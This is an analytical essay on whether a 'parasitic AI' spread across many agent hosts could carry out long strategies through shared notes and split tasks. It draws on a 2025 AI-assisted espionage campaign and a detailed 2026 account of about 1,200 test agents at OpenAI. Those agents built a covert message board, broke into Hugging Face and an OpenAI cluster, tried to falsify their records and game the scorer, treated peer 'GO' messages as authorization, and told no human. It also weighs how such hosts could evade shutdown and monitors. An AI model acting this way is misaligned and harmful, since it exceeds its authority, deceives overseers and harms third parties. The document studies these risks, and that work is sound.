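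A trace can also trigger the wrong action. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe a solitary wasp that builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, with each completed stage prompting the next. When an experimenter made a hole in the funnel's neck, the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first, because the hole resembled the one that normally prompts it to start building. A language model can reject a trace, as one agent did in the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues when a saved value didn't match the agent's own calculation. But a host may have no way to check a note that a job is finished or an account is closed.

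A deeper problem with using stigmergy to carry out a strategy is that nothing has shaped agents' ordinary reactions to serve a parasitic AI's goal. Termites' reactions produce a nest because natural selection shaped them over millions of years. For agents, someone would have to design rules that produce the right result when every host follows them locally, and that would take at least as much planning as dividing up the work.

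Agents that coordinate this way may not accomplish more. Between May 24 and July 2, 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation wrote thousands of pages on a public wiki for German-speaking software developers. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) reconstructed what they did from the wiki's records and called the wiki a stigmergic medium because nothing controlled which agent acted next. The agents settled on common formats within a day, and reports often appeared hours before later groups reached the same question.

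Even so, Lütje found no robust link between coordination and recorded progress across 510 groups of agents, and the thousands of organized pages are not evidence that the organization worked. However, the records don't show whether the agents' answers were correct, and too few groups are known to have received an answer in advance to rule out a real benefit.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

People directed the best-documented real attack to use split tasks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

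The attackers' framework split the campaign into technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and gave them to separate agents that lacked the wider context. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from research to a break-in and the choice of which data to take. The framework kept a record of each operation and combined the results, so work could continue across sessions over several days.

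No agent needed to know the whole plan, but the people running the operation knew it, and the framework kept the work on track. People also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. Some of the credentials it reported didn't work. Newer models may invent less, and hosts could test credentials themselves. Hosts would find it harder to judge whether a stolen document was important or whether an operation had become too risky to continue.

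Meyerson and colleagues argue that splitting work into tiny steps should make AI safer, because each agent sees and affects very little and is easier to audit. In the espionage campaign, narrow tasks helped the attackers by keeping the model from recognizing the harm. Whether such tasks make a system safer depends on who assigns them and who can see all of them together. Anthropic could see the activity on its own service, and eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. If a parasitic AI's hosts used several providers, there may be no single company that could see all of its activity.

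### Which strategies can be split

A strategy should be easier to split among hosts if it is repetitive, its results can be checked, and its parts don't depend much on each other's details. Repetition lets many hosts reuse one good division of the work. Checks stop errors from spreading, and having fewer dependencies keeps the handovers short.

A strategy should be harder to split among hosts if it is secret, fast-changing or contested. Every host that knows part of a secret might reveal it. If the situation changes quickly, hosts may act on outdated instructions. An opponent who adapts can also make hosts fail together, because blocking one method stops every host that uses it, and a majority vote among hosts doesn't help when they fail together.

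MAKER fits most of this, but its steps were tightly coupled, because every move depended on all the moves before it. The system worked because a short message with the positions of 20 disks gave the next agent everything it needed. Whether such a plan can work depends on how much information has to pass between steps, and most real projects require far more than MAKER did.

Ought's relay suggests that a long plan needs frequent checks along the way, not only a check of the final answer, to catch mistakes while someone can still find them. The players could find out at once whether an answer was correct, but they had no comparable test for which line of code was wrong.

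The espionage campaign is the hardest case for the claim, because it partly succeeded even though it was secret and had opponents. As the claim predicts, agents did mostly repetitive technical work, and people kept the decisions about targets and risk. But splitting the work also helped keep the plan secret from the model. And an opponent's ability to adapt matters only if the opponent reacts in time. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its full extent, and an intrusion that takes a few hours can be over long before that.

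A parasitic AI could therefore pursue some long strategies by repeating short jobs. It might collect credentials for a year, with each host searching whatever it could reach and saving what worked. But to take control of one well-defended company, it would probably need a planner that understood the whole operation, because later steps would depend on how the defenders responded. If a different host filled that role each week, each new planner would have to learn from the record what its predecessors had done and why, before the defenders' next move made that knowledge out of date.

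## The 2026 case of 1,200 isolated agents that coordinated

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is the closest real case of limited, separate agents trying to sustain a joint strategy. No human gave the roughly 1,200 agents a joint plan, and agents kept joining, crashing and running out of budget while the work continued.

Most of the evidence comes from two accounts published on August 26. One is by Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents had left for each other. The other is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which came with a longer technical report.

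### From one note to an intrusion

The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which it has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each agent worked in its own closed-off virtual computer without internet access. But they could all install software from the same internal package store, which they came to use as shared storage.

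Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could reach the flag through the specified vulnerability. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed were among these 198, which suggests that agents mostly sought help when they were stuck.

The first messages appeared two months earlier, while OpenAI was training new models.

| Date | What happened |
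|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note in the package store, asking other agents for a missing file |
| May 13 | Other agents find such notes and add their own, which turns the store into a message board |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board and reaching the internet |
| June 27 | Staff trace a security alert to ExploitGym agents but advise that the test can continue |
| July 4–6 | Heavy traffic from the agents brings the store down, and OpenAI erases the board by rebuilding it |
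| July 7–8 | OpenAI restarts its tests, and agents set up new boards |
| July 10 | An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials to the main board |
| July 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds join the attack |
| July 12 | Many agents stop at once, including the main coordinators |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| July 19 | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster, and an alert leads the company to start shutting the runs down |

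The agents broke into Hugging Face by combining leaked credentials with previously unknown software flaws. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI connected its agents to it.

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of July 13 the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never used the board.

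Rebuilding the package store erased the agents' old message board and all the notes on it, but agents were posting messages again about two days later. OpenAI says it trained the main model while the earlier board existed, and that the training rewarded agents for improvising such channels. The habit therefore probably survived in the model's weights. A parasitic AI can't change its hosts' weights, so if someone cleared its shared store, the hosts would rebuild it only if their workspace files still contained instructions to do so.

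### How work passed from one agent to another

An agent founded the main board after concluding that its task was impossible. It posted a very short request for ideas, with almost no explanation. Other agents understood the request and replied almost immediately, probably because most of them ran on the same model and had similar tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that newcomers often took up a job already under way without much deliberation. Those that arrived during the attack on Hugging Face joined it very quickly.

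Catching up became harder as the board grew. By the evening of July 9, the list of top-level messages had reached 14 megabytes, or about 3.5 million tokens at four characters each, so an agent could no longer read everything. One agent set up a personal mailbox where others could leave messages, but nobody used it. Another had the same idea a few hours later, apparently independently, and this time it spread, without anyone having decided that the board should have mailboxes. The investigators found one agent that looked into another's new mailbox and copied the idea within about seven minutes.

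The clearest handover between planners came about ten hours after the main board began. A new agent announced that it had the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the new agent could take over the research and sent it a compressed file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent learned from the file that the founder had already inspected some source code, so it didn't inspect that code again. It later organized hundreds of agents.

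This handover had two advantages that a parasitic AI couldn't count on. The founder was still running and could answer questions, and OpenAI had given the successor exactly the same problem.

Some projects also continued after the agents that started them had moved on. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 9, when the founder noticed a restricted dataset there and asked the board for credentials. About 26 hours later, another agent found some, and early on July 11 it discovered a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. A third agent, which gained the ability to run commands there that afternoon, became a leading coordinator. The founder's successor assigned some work related to the attack but was not one of its main coordinators.

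Research into the test's automated scorer passed through even more agents. An agent could observe the scorer only by submitting its answer, which ended its run. On July 9, one agent proposed a way to get information back to the board after a run had ended. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it, and then interest faded. The founder's successor later read their reports and appointed new agents to continue the work, and they recruited more volunteers. On July 11, one volunteer's run sent back part of the command that started the scorer. By then, the agent that proposed the method had decided it was too risky for its own task.

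The operation also survived the sudden loss of its leaders. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside the group shut them down. The eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were all gone by early that day. Activity fell sharply, partly because the attack hadn't turned up anything useful. But OpenAI's timeline lists further thefts of credentials and private code over the next two days, and the investigators identified another agent that was coordinating work on July 13. Some of the survivors had probably been on the board before the shutdown, so this is better evidence that a group can continue after losing its planners than that agents new to the group could restart a plan from notes.

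In one case, on July 19, new agents running a different internal model found stolen key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package store. They used these to regain administrator access to the store without needing the earlier agents' help. However, they had inherited a working tool, so they did not have to understand a plan.

### Assignments, holds and vetoes

By the investigators' rough classification, about 37,000 of the messages shared information or ideas, 19,000 were questions or requests, and fewer than 4,000 dealt explicitly with coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait.

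The founder's successor still had considerable influence. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it through other agents. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents specialized in parts of the job, which they called lanes. But when the investigators had AI agents classify why 100 agents had joined during the busiest hour, only 25 of the 100 had mentioned an assignment or a division of labor. Many apparently joined because they saw what the others were doing.

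The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could claim ownership of something, tell others to wait, or veto a proposal. One team had agreed that only one agent would write a certain file to the store. The file disappeared, and its owner stopped responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It checked how long a teammate had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

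Agents sometimes obeyed a veto even when it meant giving up an opportunity. One agent with access to an email account wanted to ask a dataset's owner for permission to use the data, but it asked the board first. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea, even though both were working alongside agents that were breaking into Hugging Face.

Nothing enforced any of these rules, and at first anyone could post under any name. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents started signing their messages cryptographically. Nineteen agents published keys that day and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

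Agents could also talk each other into giving up their tasks. One had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent argued that its own chances were already gone and that the result could help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent appears to have given in. This matters for a parasitic AI because a stranger's text was enough to change what the agent was working for, without access to its instructions or weights.

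### Where the coordination broke down

Some agents interfered with each other. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's programs kept writing to a shared dataset, blocking other agents' work, and that the agent had ignored requests to pause. Wijk and colleagues found an agent that was alarmed that someone had overwritten its files despite a hold. Another agent announced a high-stakes step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered in time.

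Agents also took on each other's goals too readily. One wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but recognized that its task didn't authorize this, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorization and continued, although the sender had no authority to give it. The same weakness would help a parasitic AI recruit hosts, but a defender or a rival payload could also easily redirect those hosts by posting its own "GO" or "STOP".

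Some agents found the board, judged the activity unethical and left, and OpenAI reports that a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. None told a human, and when the investigators searched all the transcripts, they found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

The agents' most damaging failure was misjudging the scorer. Within hours of founding the main board, they worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper and public code behind the test, which describe a second check on whether an agent used the intended vulnerability. They concluded that the scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version didn't have this check and would have accepted the answers.

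They therefore spent days trying to make their answers look legitimate. The attack on Hugging Face was largely part of this effort, and 97 of the 100 sampled agents aimed to learn about the scorer or get access to it. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

The agents had understood the paper correctly, but the original belief was wrong. It passed from one agent to the next almost unchanged, so preventing drift would not have helped. The founder included the belief in the handover as an established fact. Agents that had seen the correct flag called themselves "poisoned", and others warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

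The same agents did correct some of their other mistakes. When their virtual computers began to crash and restart without explanation, one theory was that they were short of memory. That theory lost support after agents with plenty of free memory reported the same crashes. One agent predicted when the next wave of crashes would come, and others rejected the prediction after it failed. A volunteer tried to cause a restart and never came back, and within about ten minutes others were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

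The group could test its theories about crashes by waiting for the next one. It had no comparable test for its belief about the scorer, because an agent's run ended when it submitted and the others couldn't see its score. A long strategy would depend on many beliefs that are similarly hard to test, such as whether an owner had become suspicious or a stolen file was valuable.

It is also unclear how far the agents shared a single strategy, because they had different reasons for cooperating on the attack. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 expressed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, 44 were exploring opportunistically, and 21 mentioned helping their peers, though an agent could have more than one reason. About a quarter hoped that the attack would let them restart the program they were supposed to exploit, which some thought Hugging Face might be hosting. The founder's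 successor had a similar hope and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection between Hugging Face and the program.

### How OpenAI, the investigators and skeptics read it

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It says the board let agents combine their work and computing power to do far more than any one of them could have done alone. It also describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorization, and expects criminals to use such groups deliberately. But in the same technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that pulled agents away from their goals. These descriptions are compatible, since a rare accident can reveal an ability that someone could later use on purpose.

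The investigators were less sure that the coordination had helped. They thought the group had reached some milestones that a single agent would probably have missed, but they found it hard to tell how much of the activity advanced the agents' goals and how much distracted from them. The agents were looking for a general way to fool the scorer and had not found one by July 13, when the investigation's scope ended.

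The investigators' evidence is also limited because AI agents read most of the transcripts for them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators caught several errors in the model's analysis and couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them, although they saw no sign of this. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

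Other critics have focused on OpenAI's staff. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* emphasizes that several times, including in late May, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating through a message board and did not stop the work or tell senior people. OpenAI concedes that some early signs should have led to a faster response. The alert that ended the activity came 68 days after the first note.

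The agents lasted that long because the staff who saw part of the activity didn't recognize its importance, not because the agents hid from people. The investigators found that the agents tried to deceive automated checks far more often than they tried to deceive humans. The owners of a parasitic AI's hosts would see even less, since each would see only one agent behaving slightly oddly.

Newport thinks OpenAI came close to research malpractice by using selected excerpts from models' written reasoning to suggest a single entity with malicious intent. His objection is a good reason to be careful with the figures on why agents joined the attack, which come from that reasoning. It doesn't affect the basic account, because the messages, the stolen data and the intrusions into Hugging Face are all on record.

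Readers of his essay argued about whether the cooperation was emergent, that is, whether it arose without anyone designing it. One questioned the term, saying OpenAI had trained the model to persist and collaborate. Another replied that OpenAI had trained models to hand out parts of a single task, which is quite different from hundreds of agents with separate tasks organizing themselves without a manager.

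OpenAI says its training unintentionally led to the behavior. It had trained models to work together through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool left notes in shared places, other agents found them, and the training rewarded the result. The rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply during one training run. Agents whose models lacked this training would probably be less likely to start a board on their own, and a payload would have to include instructions to do so.

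### How a parasitic AI's position would differ

A parasitic AI would have a harder time forming a group. The July agents joined without being hijacked, because they were stuck and the board offered help with a problem that many of them shared. A typical host can do its job and has an owner waiting for the result, so the payload would have to give it a reason to cooperate and overcome any reluctance. But the payload could give every host the same goal from the start, which the July agents never had.

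Its hosts would also find it harder to understand each other. Nearly all the July agents ran on one internal model, and they could follow messages so terse that the investigators often needed a lot of context to interpret them. Hosts on different models would need longer explanations, which take up more of the context window and leave more room for misunderstanding. A mixture of models could in theory help a parasitic AI avoid shared mistakes, but it might not have prevented the mistake about the scorer, which the agents took from a published paper that another model could easily have read the same way.

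Few hosts would be as persistent or cooperative as the internal model. OpenAI had trained it for both qualities, never meant to release it, and has since locked away its weights. OpenAI is now training newer models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. Still, some agents running on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol joined the board and took part in the attack, so a model may not need special training to join an existing group.

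Safeguards would further hinder a parasitic AI whose hosts ran on a major provider's models. OpenAI had switched off some protections to measure what its models could do. In later tests, it found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and framework that customers get. It also found that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved its monitors after studying this incident, so they might do worse against something unfamiliar. A host running an open-weight model on its owner's computer might have no such protection.

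The July agents found each other easily because they all had access to the same package store. A parasitic AI would find it harder to bring its scattered hosts together, because its payload would have to direct them to a common store. The shared infrastructure also allowed OpenAI to end the whole operation. Its staff stopped the test runs, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and later removed the package store from the research environment. Nobody could do that to hosts with hundreds of different owners, so a parasitic AI would be harder to shut down unless its store depended on a single company that could delete it.

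A parasitic AI would start with much better access than the July agents, which had to break out of closed-off environments before they could do anything on the internet. Many ordinary agents already have internet access, an email account and their owner's credentials.

The difference in thinking time may matter most for a long strategy. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the board, and some ran for several days with little else to do. Their transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. A host that could spare 50,000 tokens a day would need 100 days to use five million. It would have that long if its owner noticed nothing, whereas the July agents had less than a week between founding the main board and losing access to Hugging Face. But passwords would expire and models would change in the meantime, and each host would have to resume the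 work from its notes about a hundred times.
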